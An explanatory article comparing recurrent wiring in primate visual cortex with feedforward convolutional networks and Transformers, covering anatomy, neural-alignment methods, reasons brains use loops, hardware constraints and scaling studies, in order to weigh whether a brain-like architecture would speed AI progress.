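# Recurrent cortex, convolutional networks, and whether a better architecture would speed up AI

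## How cortex and convolutional networks are wired

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and a large part of it deals with the senses. A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a layered computer model, loosely inspired by the visual part of the cortex, that applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Both can identify a dog from a pattern of light, but they are wired differently. Signals in cortex run forwards, sideways and backwards, so a neuron's output can return and influence its own input, which neuroscientists call recurrence. A CNN is feedforward, meaning that signals only run forwards from layer to layer.

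The difference invites an argument about AI:

1. Cortex is recurrent.
2. CNNs are not.
3. Brains learn well and run on very little power.
4. So AI may be using the wrong architecture, and progress would go much faster with the right one.

This version comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Hartmann (2023) had argued in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* that AI would soon run into several kinds of limits, including limits on better algorithms. A commenter replied that current AI uses data very inefficiently compared with humans, which seems to leave room for improvement, and asked whether computational neuroscience, the field of Hartmann's PhD, had anything to add. Hartmann conceded that the point about algorithms was his weakest. He wrote that the brain runs on 12 watts, so there must be huge efficiency gains somewhere, and "maybe we're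 just using the wrong architecture". He listed this as one possibility, along with a head start from evolution and differences in hardware. He also mentioned that he had done his doctorate on something related and had given up.

The second step concerns CNNs, but today's leading AI systems are mostly Transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel and mix information between them through an operation called attention. Nayebi (2026) points out in an aside in *How behavior shapes recurrent circuits across sensory systems and species* that Transformers lack recurrent connections too, so one can restate the argument for them. However, the comparison between CNNs and visual cortex bears on Transformers only indirectly.

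### What a convolutional network computes

Take a tiny image, five pixels by five, black (0) except for a white (1) vertical bar two pixels wide. Next to it is a filter, which is just a small grid of numbers called weights:

```
image            filter

0 1 1 0 0        -1  1
0 1 1 0 0        -1  1
0 1 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 0
```

The network places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds the four products. The left column of the filter covers black pixels and the right column covers white ones, so the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. One pixel to the right, both columns cover white pixels, so the sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The next position gives −2 and the last gives 0. Because all the rows of the image are the same, each of the four output rows is 2, 0, −2, 0. This filter detects vertical edges, giving a positive number where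 the image changes from dark to bright and a negative number where it changes from bright to dark.

The convolutional layer applied the same four weights at all 16 positions. A layer that connected each of the 25 pixels to each of 16 output units separately would need 400 weights. Sharing weights leaves far fewer to learn, and it also builds in the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one corner of an image is worth detecting in the others. Machine learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for an assumption built into a design before it is trained on any data.

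The network then applies a nonlinearity, usually by replacing negative numbers with zero, which turns each row into 2, 0, 0, 0. Without a nonlinearity between them, stacked layers could be replaced by a single layer, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to one weighted sum.

Many CNNs then pool the output, dividing it into blocks, here two by two, and keeping only the largest number in each. The four-by-four grid shrinks to two rows that each read 2, 0. If the white bar moves one pixel to the right, the filter gives 0, 2, 0, −2, the nonlinearity gives 0, 2, 0, 0, and pooling gives 2, 0 again. The network has discarded the exact position of the edge but kept the fact that there is one on the left.

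A real CNN has many filters in each layer, and each second-layer filter takes the outputs of all the first-layer filters as input. Units in deeper layers also depend on larger areas of the image. In the toy example, a pooled unit depends on a three-by-three patch of pixels, and a two-by-two filter applied to the pooled grid would depend on the whole image. Later layers can therefore combine edges into corners and textures, and eventually into parts of objects. The last layer produces a score for each category.

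A CNN's filters are learned in training, not written by hand. A procedure called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed, and then adjusts the weights slightly. This is a separate calculation for changing the weights, though it can resemble the kind of feedback cortex has. When a trained CNN classifies a picture, signals travel only forward through the layers.

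Nayebi credits visual neuroscience with two features of the CNN design, the hierarchy of stages and the tiling of the visual field, but the design does not include recurrence. Yamins (2025), in *Recurrence and Feedback in the Visual System*, a Stanford lecture, calls CNNs of reasonable depth the best models so far of the brain's object recognition system, then lists their flaws. The architectural flaw is the lack of recurrence and feedback. The others concern training: CNNs need too many labelled examples, they learn from clean still images while animals see noisy video, and they use backpropagation. This list complicates the four-step argument, because a brain that learns more efficiently than a CNN differs from it in at least four ways.

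### The ventral stream

In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral stream. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes this as a series of areas running from V1, the primary visual area, through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons later in the series respond to larger patches of the visual field, and IT neurons respond selectively to an object's identity even when its position, size or background changes. In these respects, the ventral stream clearly resembles a CNN.

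Most of the detailed evidence comes from macaque monkeys. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used recordings from two of them, and counted V1 responses from 40 milliseconds after an image appeared and V4 responses from 70 milliseconds, to match the typical delay in each area. IT responses follow at around 100 milliseconds. Human responses begin later. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports a median delay of 138.5 milliseconds in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the temporal lobe. A primate looking around freely moves its eyes only every 200 to 250 milliseconds, so after the first wave of signals reaches the end of a macaque's ventral stream, the loops have roughly another 100 milliseconds to act.

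Timing can sometimes reveal feedback between visual areas. Yamins cites responses to illusory contours, which are edges that people perceive but that aren't drawn in the image. V2 becomes sensitive to them at 65 milliseconds, and V1 only at 100. V1 comes before V2 in the chain, so a single forward sweep would produce the opposite order. The natural explanation is that V2 sends a signal back to V1.

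#### Which way a connection runs

*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* divides the visual system's connections into feedforward (from lower to higher areas), lateral (within an area) and feedback (from higher to lower areas). Cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down, and feedforward and feedback connections use different ones, so anatomists can tell them apart under a microscope. Fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, end in layer 4 of V1, according to *Laminar functional magnetic resonance imaging in vision research*. Feedback fibres start in upper or deep layers and end outside layer 4.

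The same division holds further up the visual hierarchy, according to the review *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream* (Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026). Feedforward input arrives in layer 4, and feedback dominates the layers above and below it. Within V1, V2 and V4, horizontal connections run for millimetres and link neurons with similar preferences. Feedback from IT to V4 and from V4 to V2 is plentiful, and neighbouring parts of one area project to neighbouring parts of the other.

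#### What anatomists have counted

*Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (1991), by Felleman and Van Essen, is the classic inventory of connections between visual areas. They collected the published evidence on 32 visual and visual-association areas of the macaque and found reports of 305 pathways, 31% of the 992 possible. Of these, 242 formed 121 two-way pairs. The other 63 had no known return pathway, but 58 of them had not been clearly tested for one. Only five had been clearly tested and still appeared one-way.

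They then used the layer rule to arrange the areas on 10 levels. About a tenth of the pathways and relationships did not fit cleanly. A later analysis found some 150,000 arrangements that fitted the same data equally well, so the ordering is looser than the famous wiring diagram suggests. But nearly all the connections were two-way, which Felleman and Van Essen thought was enough to rule out a strictly serial system like a plain CNN.

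In a list of pathways, a connection of ten axons counts the same as one of ten thousand. Retrograde tracing measures how many neurons each pathway contains. The experimenter injects a dye into one area, where axon endings take it up and carry it back to their cell bodies, and then counts the coloured cells across the hemisphere. *Anatomy of hierarchy* (Markov, Vezoli and colleagues, 2013) reports these counts for 339 pathways into 11 areas of macaque cortex. There were twice as many feedback pathways as feedforward ones, but the feedforward pathways contained more neurons on average, and the total number of neurons projecting to an area was about the same in both directions. In these data, the common claim that the brain has more feedback than feedforward wiring is true of pathways but not of neurons.

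Both kinds of connection are a minority, because most cortical connections stay within a single area. After injections in eight macaque areas, *Weight consistency specifies regularities of macaque cortical networks* found about 80% of the labelled neurons in the injected area, 15% in neighbouring areas, 3% in more distant cortex, and 1.3% below the cortex. For V1, the last group includes the thalamic cells that deliver the signal from the eye. Similarly, in cats, *A strong direct link from the layer 3/4 border to layer 6* found that 81% of the labelled cells feeding layer 6 of primary visual cortex were in the same area. *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures* (Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues, 2013) estimated that only about 20% of all cortical connections run between areas. This was despite more sensitive tracing, which found two thirds of the possible links among 29 areas,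 twice the density in the 1991 inventory.

Some of the local wiring carries signals forward within an area, from layer 4 to the other layers, so these figures don't mean that cortex is 80% recurrent. A count of cells is also a poor measure of influence, since a very small number of thalamic cells is evidently enough to drive V1. But Markov and colleagues do say that the local circuits include loops of mutual excitation, which presumably shape and amplify the sparse input from outside.

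The argument is therefore right in its first two steps, that cortex is full of loops and that a CNN has none. But the anatomy cannot show how much the loops contribute to recognising a cup at a glance. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, knew about these connections and still concluded that the brain solves rapid recognition by "largely feedforward computations".

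### Recurrence over time, over a sequence and over depth

"Recurrent" covers several arrangements, and a result about one may not apply to another. They differ in what changes from one pass through the loop to the next.

In cortex, recurrence can keep changing the response to an input that stays the same. If a unit's new state is half its old state plus its input, and the input stays at 1, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and settles towards 2. Real circuits do more than settle towards a fixed value. Dunnhofer and colleagues cite classic recordings in which the early response of IT neurons to a still image carried coarse information, such as whether it showed a face, and the later response carried identity.

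An LSTM (long short-term memory, the design that led language modelling before the Transformer) is recurrent over positions in a sequence. It reads a text one word at a time, so each step brings a new input. If the toy unit receives the sequence 1, 0, 0, its state goes 1, 0.5, 0.25. The loop serves here as a fading memory of the first item. Instead of the fixed "half", an LSTM has gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it recalculates at each step. As Yamins explains, the gates determine how much of the old state to throw away, how much of the new input to store, and how much of the result to output.

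A looped transformer is recurrent over depth. An ordinary transformer with 12 layers has 12 sets of weights and applies each set once. A looped one might apply a block of three layers four times, which gives 12 layers' worth of computation from three layers' worth of weights. It processes all the positions together, and all the loops happen within one forward pass.

Looping over depth resembles recurrence in cortex more than an LSTM does, because a looped transformer and cortex both keep processing an input that has not changed. The likeness is only rough, since a looped transformer repeats one block a set number of times, whereas cortex runs many loops of different lengths at once, within and between areas, while the eyes keep supplying new images. An engineer can also unroll any of these systems that runs for a fixed number of steps, writing it out as a deeper feedforward network with repeated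 weights, so the distinction between recurrent and feedforward networks is less sharp than it looks in wiring diagrams.

### How researchers compare a network with neurons

Researchers usually judge how good a CNN is as a model of V4 by its neural alignment. This measures how well the model's internal activity predicts recorded neural responses to new stimuli, after correcting for noise in the recordings.

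The experimenter shows a monkey a large set of images and counts the spikes of each recorded neuron in a short window after each image appears. The same images go through the network, and the activity of the units in one layer becomes a list of features for each image. Then comes the linear readout. For each neuron, a regression looks for the weights that best turn the features into the neuron's response:

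predicted response = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here f₁ to fₙ are the activities of the n units for a given image, and b and the w's are the numbers to fit. The regression is fitted on some of the images and scored on others. In the standard version, the network's filters are trained on a task such as naming objects and then frozen, so only b and the w's depend on data from the monkey.

The restriction to a weighted sum matters because a more powerful readout could do the visual processing itself and make almost any network look like a brain. With a linear readout, the network's layer must already contain the information in nearly the same form as the neuron. This is still a lenient test, since the readout can combine thousands of units to imitate one neuron, and no single unit has to behave like that neuron.

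The correction for noise is needed because a neuron's spike count varies even when a monkey sees the same picture twice, and no model that works from the picture can predict that variation. Repeating images makes it possible to measure this noise. The macaque V4 study mentioned above used tens of thousands of images to fit the models, most of them shown once, and a separate set of 75 images shown many times. The variation between repeats of one image is noise, and the remaining variation is the most a model could in principle explain, a limit called the noise ceiling.

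Suppose 60% of the variance in a neuron's responses depends on the image and the other 40% is noise. A model that predicts 45% of the total variance then scores 45/60, or 75% of what was possible. (Some groups work with correlations in place of variance, which changes the numbers, so scores from different papers do not always compare.)

A high score means that a weighted mix of the network's units rises and falls with the neuron's response from image to image. It doesn't show that the network computes that response in the same way. The spike count for a V4 neuron ran from 70 to 160 milliseconds, so it included both the first forward wave and anything that lateral and feedback connections added afterwards. A purely feedforward model can predict that count well even if those connections helped produce it, and Dunnhofer and colleagues warn that models with similar peak scores may compute very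 differently over time.

A harder test scores the prediction in short time slices, for example every 10 milliseconds. Given a still picture, a CNN produces a single set of activities that doesn't change over time. If the regression can fit new weights for each slice, the prediction can still follow the neuron's time course to some extent, because the weights change. With fixed weights, the prediction is constant, and any change over time in the neuron's response to that picture counts as error.

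## Why brains use loops

A feedforward network can compute anything that a loop can compute in a limited number of steps, so it is not obvious why cortex has so many loops. In *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), van Bergen and Kriegeskorte consider three explanations. Loops may suit the brain's limits on space, time and energy, which differ from a computer's. They may have only a supporting role, such as directing attention, while a feedforward core does the recognising. Or a recurrent algorithm may be a better way to see. The paper argues for the third explanation, which would matter most for AI because a better algorithm could also help a machine.

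### Unrolling a loop

Take again the toy unit that adds a constant input of 1 to half its old state, and replace its loop with four separate units in a row, A to D. Each receives the same input of 1, plus half the output of the unit before it:

```
loop       step 1: 1    step 2: 1.5    step 3: 1.75    step 4: 1.875
unrolled   unit A: 1    unit B: 1.5    unit C: 1.75    unit D: 1.875
```

Unit D ends up with exactly the number that the loop reaches at step 4. The same trick works for a network of any size. If x is the image, h₀ is the network's starting activity, and f is whatever the network does in one step, then after four steps its activity is

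h₄ = f(f(f(f(h₀, x), x), x), x)

A feedforward network with four layers, each computing f, gives the same answer, and for T steps it needs T layers.

The unrolled network has a fixed depth, though, while the loop can run for five steps or fifty. A loop that keeps taking in new input, for example to track a moving object, would unroll into an infinitely deep network. A deep network can fold into a loop only if its layers all do the same thing. But if the four copies in the unrolled network can learn different weights, that network can compute everything the loop can in four steps, and more. The case for the loop therefore has to rest on something other than the range of functions it can compute.

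A residual network, or ResNet, is a very deep network in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If all the layers share the same weights, a ResNet is exactly a shallow recurrent network. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) conjectured that ResNets work so well because they imitate the recurrent computations of cortex. In their tests on small images, sharing the weights preserved most of the performance.

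Liao and Poggio estimated that activity takes around 10 milliseconds to pass from one visual area to the next. At that speed, passing through the 1,202 layers of the largest ResNets at the time would take 12 seconds. The brain has time for about 20 steps between two eye movements. Slow neurons limit the number of steps whether the brain uses loops or not, so they don't explain why it uses them.

### The same computation in tissue and on a chip

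Suppose a block has 1,000 units, each connected to all 1,000, for a total of a million weights. One design runs this block four times, and another stacks four copies of it.

| | Loop in tissue | Stack in tissue | Loop on a chip | Stack on a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 1 million | 4 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| Physical units | 1,000 neurons | 4,000 neurons | the chip's arithmetic circuits | the same circuits |
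| Multiplications per image | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Delay | 4 passes | 4 passes | 4 passes | 4 passes |

In the brain, each weight is a synapse and each unit is a cell, so the stack needs four times as many synapses and cells as the loop. The loop saves no operations or time. It can also process fewer images in a given time, because it needs four passes before it can start a new image, while the stack can start one after every pass. That probably matters little to an animal whose eyes move only four or five times a second.

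A chip uses the same circuits to compute each layer of a network in turn, rather than having a separate physical part for each unit. A stack of layers therefore needs no more circuits than a loop, and the loop saves only the memory for three million numbers.

#### Space and wiring

A brain benefits from using less tissue. According to *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, the energy a brain uses to keep its cells electrically charged grows with the amount of cell material, and the energy it uses to send a signal grows with the distance the signal travels. *Making BREAD* puts white matter, the long-distance cabling, at about half of the human brain. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte add that an animal has to learn the strength of each synapse from limited experience or inherit it through a genome of limited capacity.

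*Cooperative coding of continuous variables in networks with sparsity constraint* (Züge, Schieferstein and Memmesheimer, 2025) analyses the trade-off in using recurrence to save synapses. In its model, each neuron in a layer should respond most to one preferred input, such as a bar at a certain angle, and less to inputs further away. If a neuron responds to its preferred input and d inputs on either side, a feedforward network needs 2d + 1 synapses for that neuron, one from each input. A recurrent neuron needs only three synapses however large d is, one from its preferred input and one from each of its two neighbouring neurons, because the neighbours pass on what they receive from their own neighbours.

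With d = 10, that means 3 synapses instead of 21. But the recurrent layer takes about 1 + 2d² = 201 times as long to settle. If a single neuron takes 10 milliseconds, the layer takes about two seconds, which is far too slow for vision. Züge and colleagues shortened the settling time by adding inhibition that follows the excitation after a short delay. The excitation can then be very strong at first without running out of control. If the delay is a tenth of the neuron's own response time, their formula gives a settling time about 3 times that of a single neuron, though simulated networks took somewhat longer. This requires six synapses instead of three.

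In this model, loops save synapses and space but don't reduce the energy needed to run the network. At steady state, the feedforward network and the simple recurrent one use the same energy. Adding inhibition increases energy use because the neurons then have to sustain excitatory and inhibitory currents that largely cancel out.

Chips also use a lot of energy moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A loop could save some of this energy by reusing weights that have already been fetched. *MobileLLM* (2024), a language model design for phones, reuses weights in this way. The fast memory next to the phone's processor holds around 20 megabytes, usually enough for only one block of the model, so the phone runs each block twice before fetching the next.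 In a data centre, each fetched weight usually serves many examples at once, which already reduces the energy used per example. This advantage of loops therefore applies more to phones than to training large models.

#### Saving energy by predicting

Loops might also save energy by helping the brain predict its sensory input. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain continually makes such predictions and inhibits the part of the input it predicted correctly, so mainly the surprises need further processing. Predicting from past input requires some kind of memory, which recurrent connections can supply.

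*Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (Ali, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this could arise only from a need to save energy. The networks had 784 units, one for each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit. The digits appeared in numerical order from a random starting point, returning to zero after nine, in different handwriting each time. Training aimed only to reduce the size of each unit's total input, whether positive or negative, which stood in for the energy used by spikes and synapses. The networks could learn only the connections between units, so they could not turn down the signal from the pixels.

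The networks learned to predict the next digit and to inhibit the units that digit was about to excite. About 17 units in each network specialised in prediction, mostly near the edges of the picture, where there is rarely ink. When the researchers disabled these units, the network could still cancel a blurry average of all the digits, but it no longer sharpened its prediction as the sequence went on.

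The result depends on how one counts energy. When Ali and colleagues penalised only the units' output, strong, imprecise inhibition silenced the networks, and they did not learn sharp predictions. Later work extends the idea to more realistic settings. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) extends it to neurons that communicate in spikes. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) describes a network trained on a series of glimpses along with signals about the coming eye movement. The network learned to predict what the eye would land on.

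Ali and colleagues gave their networks loops from the start, so their experiment is better evidence about how a brain short of energy would use its loops than about why it has them. *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers still debate whether predictive coding reduces energy use. A chip would also gain much less from predictive coding than a brain might. An ordinary matrix multiplication takes as many operations for a unit with zero activity as for any other, so quiet units save little energy unless the hardware can skip them.

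### Loops as a better algorithm

Other advantages that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte list do not depend on biological tissue. For example, a recurrent network can run longer on harder images. They describe one that stops once its confidence is high enough, which lets a single network trade speed against accuracy. However, when it used as many operations on average as a feedforward network, it was only about as accurate.

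Feedback can also bring in goals and expectations from outside the visual system. For example, someone looking for red berries becomes more sensitive to red. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that this may need only one sweep of signals down to prepare the visual areas and one sweep up to interpret the image, so the core of recognition could still be feedforward.

Their more ambitious claim is about inference, which here means working back from an image to whatever caused it. Suppose a pixel's brightness is always twice the strength of a lamp, and the brightness is 6. A loop can start with a guess of 1 for the strength. That predicts a brightness of 2, which is 4 too low, so the loop raises the guess by a quarter of the error, to 2. The next guesses are 2.5 and 2.75, approaching 3. A feedforward network could halve the brightness and get 3 in one step.

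A loop is pointless when a calculation is as easy backwards as forwards. A graphics program can easily draw a cup half hidden behind a teapot, but no simple formula recovers the cup and the teapot from the picture. A feedforward network has to learn an approximate shortcut. Researchers call the resulting error, compared with what full iteration could achieve, the amortization gap. A loop can instead make a guess, predict the image it would produce, and correct the guess. If the forward process is simpler than its inverse, this might be easier to learn and cope better with unfamiliar images.

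Repetition can also reduce how much a brain has to store. Edges in an image can join into too many different contours to store a template for each. A rule for which neighbouring edges belong together takes much less storage, and applying it repeatedly can trace a contour of any shape.

All of this could carry over to chips, but this part of the case has the least evidence. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte concede that the networks that inferred causes in this way were still simple, had learned only easy tasks, and could not compete on harder ones. Iteration also takes time, both during use and in every round of training.

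### Why training hardware favours parallel work

AI companies train their models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that an H100, a standard GPU at the time, can do 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. It stays busy only when multiplying matrices of roughly 900 by 900 or larger. NVIDIA's specifications for its newer Rubin GPUs imply about 440 operations per byte, so the gap between calculation speed and memory speed has grown.

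Wide layers and large batches of examples supply enough independent work to fill such a chip. But layers have to run one after another, and so do the weight updates in training. If a computation has 1,000 steps and each needs the result of the one before, 1,000 extra GPUs can't run the steps in parallel.

Training a recurrent network usually involves backpropagation through time, in which the computer unrolls the network, records its activity at each step, and applies ordinary backpropagation to the result. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes such training over long sequences as close to the worst case for current hardware, because it consists of small operations that must run in strict order, and memory limits their speed. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte object that the method optimises the output only at the steps the researcher scores, so the network may give the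 right answer at step ten and then drift away from it. They speculate that a breakthrough in recurrent vision will need another way of training.

Short loops don't have this problem, because running one block four times is no more serial than running a stack of four layers. The problem arises when a loop runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, as when an LSTM reads a long text. This helped the Transformer displace recurrent networks like the LSTM.

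Some problems may need long chains of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares many easy Sudokus with one hard one. More processors speed up the easy puzzles, because many squares can be filled in independently, but in the hard puzzle each square depends on others. Many researchers believe, though no one has proved, that some efficiently solvable problems cannot be split up in this way. If they are right, a network of fixed depth and manageable size cannot solve every case of those problems. Recurrent networks and networks that repeat their layers can take more steps as the problem grows. So can an ordinary Transformer that writes out its reasoning, as today's language models already do, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. The argument is about the worst case, and according to the paper, parallel methods may handle most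 cases that come up in practice.

Unrolling shows that the two designs can compute the same function, but not which one learns it from less data or computation. Sharing weights across steps might help, because every example trains the same weights several times, or it might hurt, because the steps can no longer specialise. Only experiments can settle this, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte want them to match the two kinds of network in a meaningful way. Experimenters could give both networks the same number of weights. They could also give both the same sequence of operations, which leaves the feedforward network with many more weights. The first comparison is more useful for explaining why evolution might have favoured loops, since a brain has to limit its number of synapses, while the second is more useful to a company that pays for training by the operation.

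## Predicting neurons in sensory cortex with convolutional networks

Feedforward networks have been among the best predictors of neurons in the higher visual areas since 2014, even though they have no loops and cortex is full of them. Their scores have since levelled off, and researchers disagree about whether the newest networks are getting worse at predicting these neurons.

### Choosing networks by how well they recognise objects

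Before 2014, neuroscientists had fairly accurate models of V1, where many neurons behave like edge detectors. V4 and IT were much harder to model. Models based on theories of these areas missed important features of the neurons' responses, and models fitted directly to neural data had little success in predicting those responses.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that were good at recognising objects, then checked whether those networks resembled the brain.

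The researchers recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of computer-generated objects from eight categories, including chairs, faces and planes. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and each had a randomly chosen background, so the background gave no clue to the object. Each picture stayed on the screen for 100 milliseconds, and they averaged each site's firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

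They then generated thousands of small CNNs with one to three layers. Each had 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the type of pooling. The filters were random numbers drawn from a range that the settings fixed, rather than learned by backpropagation. For each network, the researchers measured how well a simple classifier could name the object's category from the network's output, and how well a linear readout could predict responses at the IT sites.

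Networks that were better at classification tended to be better at predicting IT. The correlation was 0.55 across randomly chosen networks, and 0.78 across networks that a computer search had optimised for classification. The best classifiers predicted IT as well as networks that a similar search had optimised for that purpose, even though the search for classifiers used no neural data.

Yamins and colleagues therefore looked for a much better classifier. They combined several deeper networks into one with four layers and 1,250 outputs, which they selected on one set of objects and tested on another, where it matched human accuracy. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below the top matched V4 best, at 51.7%.

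The researchers tested whether IT neurons just signal categories, in which case any good classifier would predict them. A hypothetical model that was always given the correct category predicted IT better than chance but less well than the CNN. The readout also captured the overall pattern of IT responses to categories left out of the fitting.

Later work used CNNs with learned filters and, according to *STSBench*, showed that early layers predict V1 and later layers predict V4 and IT. This ordering is approximate. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 usually matched a later layer than V1, but the two matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on a few simple tasks, such as finding edges.

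### What happens as networks get larger

If better classifiers are also better models of the brain, then progress in AI should advance neuroscience without extra work. Researchers can test whether they are with Brain-Score, an online benchmark with a public leaderboard. Anyone can submit a network, and the site scores it against data from dozens of experiments on neurons and behaviour.

The submitted networks differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what causes a high score. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. Most were CNNs. The rest included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, and CORnet-S, a CNN with recurrent connections. The training photographs came from ImageNet,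 a standard collection of over a million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, or from EcoSet, one meant to reflect the objects that matter to people. Some networks were trained on the full collection and others on as little as one picture per category.

Gokce and Schrimpf then measured two kinds of alignment using Brain-Score's data. Neural alignment was the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over V1, V2, V4 and IT. Behavioural alignment was how closely a network's pattern of mistakes, such as which objects it confuses with each other, matched that of primates. After the correction for noise, the best possible score is 1.

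Two curves summarise how the scores change with training:

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The first number in each formula is the score that the curve approaches as C grows, and the second term is the remaining gap. Some values from the formulas show the difference:

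| Training computation | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Limit | 0.48 | 1 |

Ten times more computation closes about 31% of the gap between neural alignment and its limit, but only 13% of the gap for behavioural alignment. The limit for neural alignment is low, however. At the bottom of the table, another tenfold increase in computation adds only 0.02 to neural alignment and 0.08 to behavioural alignment.

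The behavioural curve has a limit of 1, but reaching even 0.9 would take around 10³² FLOP, a trillion times the largest amount in the table. This figure is very rough, because the published exponent has only one significant digit, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

The limit of 0.48 and the 48.5% from 2014 measure different things. The 0.48 is a correlation and covers V1, V2 and V4 as well as IT. The 48.5% is the share of variance explained in IT, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.70.

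Architecture made a large difference at the start of training. Ordinary CNNs had fairly high neural alignment before training, although every network began with almost no behavioural alignment. So some of the resemblance to cortex comes from the convolutional design itself. With enough training, the different designs reached similar levels of alignment.

Adding training images improved alignment more than enlarging the network did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, with ten times more computation, alignment is best when the dataset is about five times as large and the network twice as large. The type of image mattered too, since training on handwritten digits hardly improved alignment. Scale improved alignment most for IT and behaviour, and least for V1 and V2.

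They also tested 94 networks that other groups had trained, some on much larger collections of images. Neural alignment levelled off in these as well.

#### Eight datasets instead of one benchmark

A plateau on a few recordings might reflect a peculiarity of those recordings. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the analysis to eight datasets. Three came from electrodes in macaque visual cortex. The other five came from people: two used fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen, two used EEG, which records electrical signals at the scalp, and one used MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields.

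Alignment plateaued with all four recording methods, but at different levels. In one comparison, the linear readout scored 0.80 on the largest macaque dataset, 0.69 on the largest fMRI dataset and 0.25 on the noisiest EEG dataset, even after noise correction.

The designs differed sharply when training images were scarce, but they again converged with more data and computation. The recurrent CORnet-S led with little data, but vision transformers could overtake it with more data and computation. If recurrence gave a network a representation that feedforward networks could not learn, one would expect the lead to last, but it did not, at least for still images and these scores.

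The researchers also trained the networks partly on brain data. This raised the average alignment of a small vision transformer only slightly, from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement often carried over to other datasets and recording methods, so the network had learned more than the quirks of one experiment.

Scores improved most when the researchers kept the network the same and fitted the readout on more pairs of images and brain responses. Each doubling of the number of pairs raised scores by roughly the same amount. The fitted curves level off at about 0.8 for the largest fMRI dataset and above 0.9 for the largest macaque dataset. The curves for four of the noisier human datasets reach a perfect 1.0, but this is a long extrapolation from low scores.

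A better readout also helped. One that used attention to select relevant parts of the image, and shared some of its weights between animals, raised the score on the largest macaque dataset from 0.80 to 0.85. It had about a tenth as many weights as the linear readout.

These results suggest another explanation for the plateau. A network that scores 0.48 may contain much more information about the neurons than the readout can extract from a few thousand images, so the missing part of the score does not measure how much recurrence would add.

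### Whether the most accurate networks are getting worse

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues that networks' alignment with the brain is now falling. On Brain-Score, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted IT better until accuracy reached about 70%, where they explained around half of the neural variance. Above 70%, more accurate networks tended to predict IT less well. The network at the turning point was a recurrent CNN, but one model is weak evidence about recurrence in general.

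This analysis used the same IT recordings as the 2014 study, so the decline could be specific to that dataset. However, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same decline in 104 networks on three of Brain-Score's IT datasets, and in 135 networks on a separate set of recordings. For that set, two monkeys fixated on different points in natural photographs, so the researchers could map which parts of each photograph excited the neurons.

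The 2025 paper extended this second analysis to hundreds of networks. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, matched IT no better than the 2019 network MobileNetV3 did.

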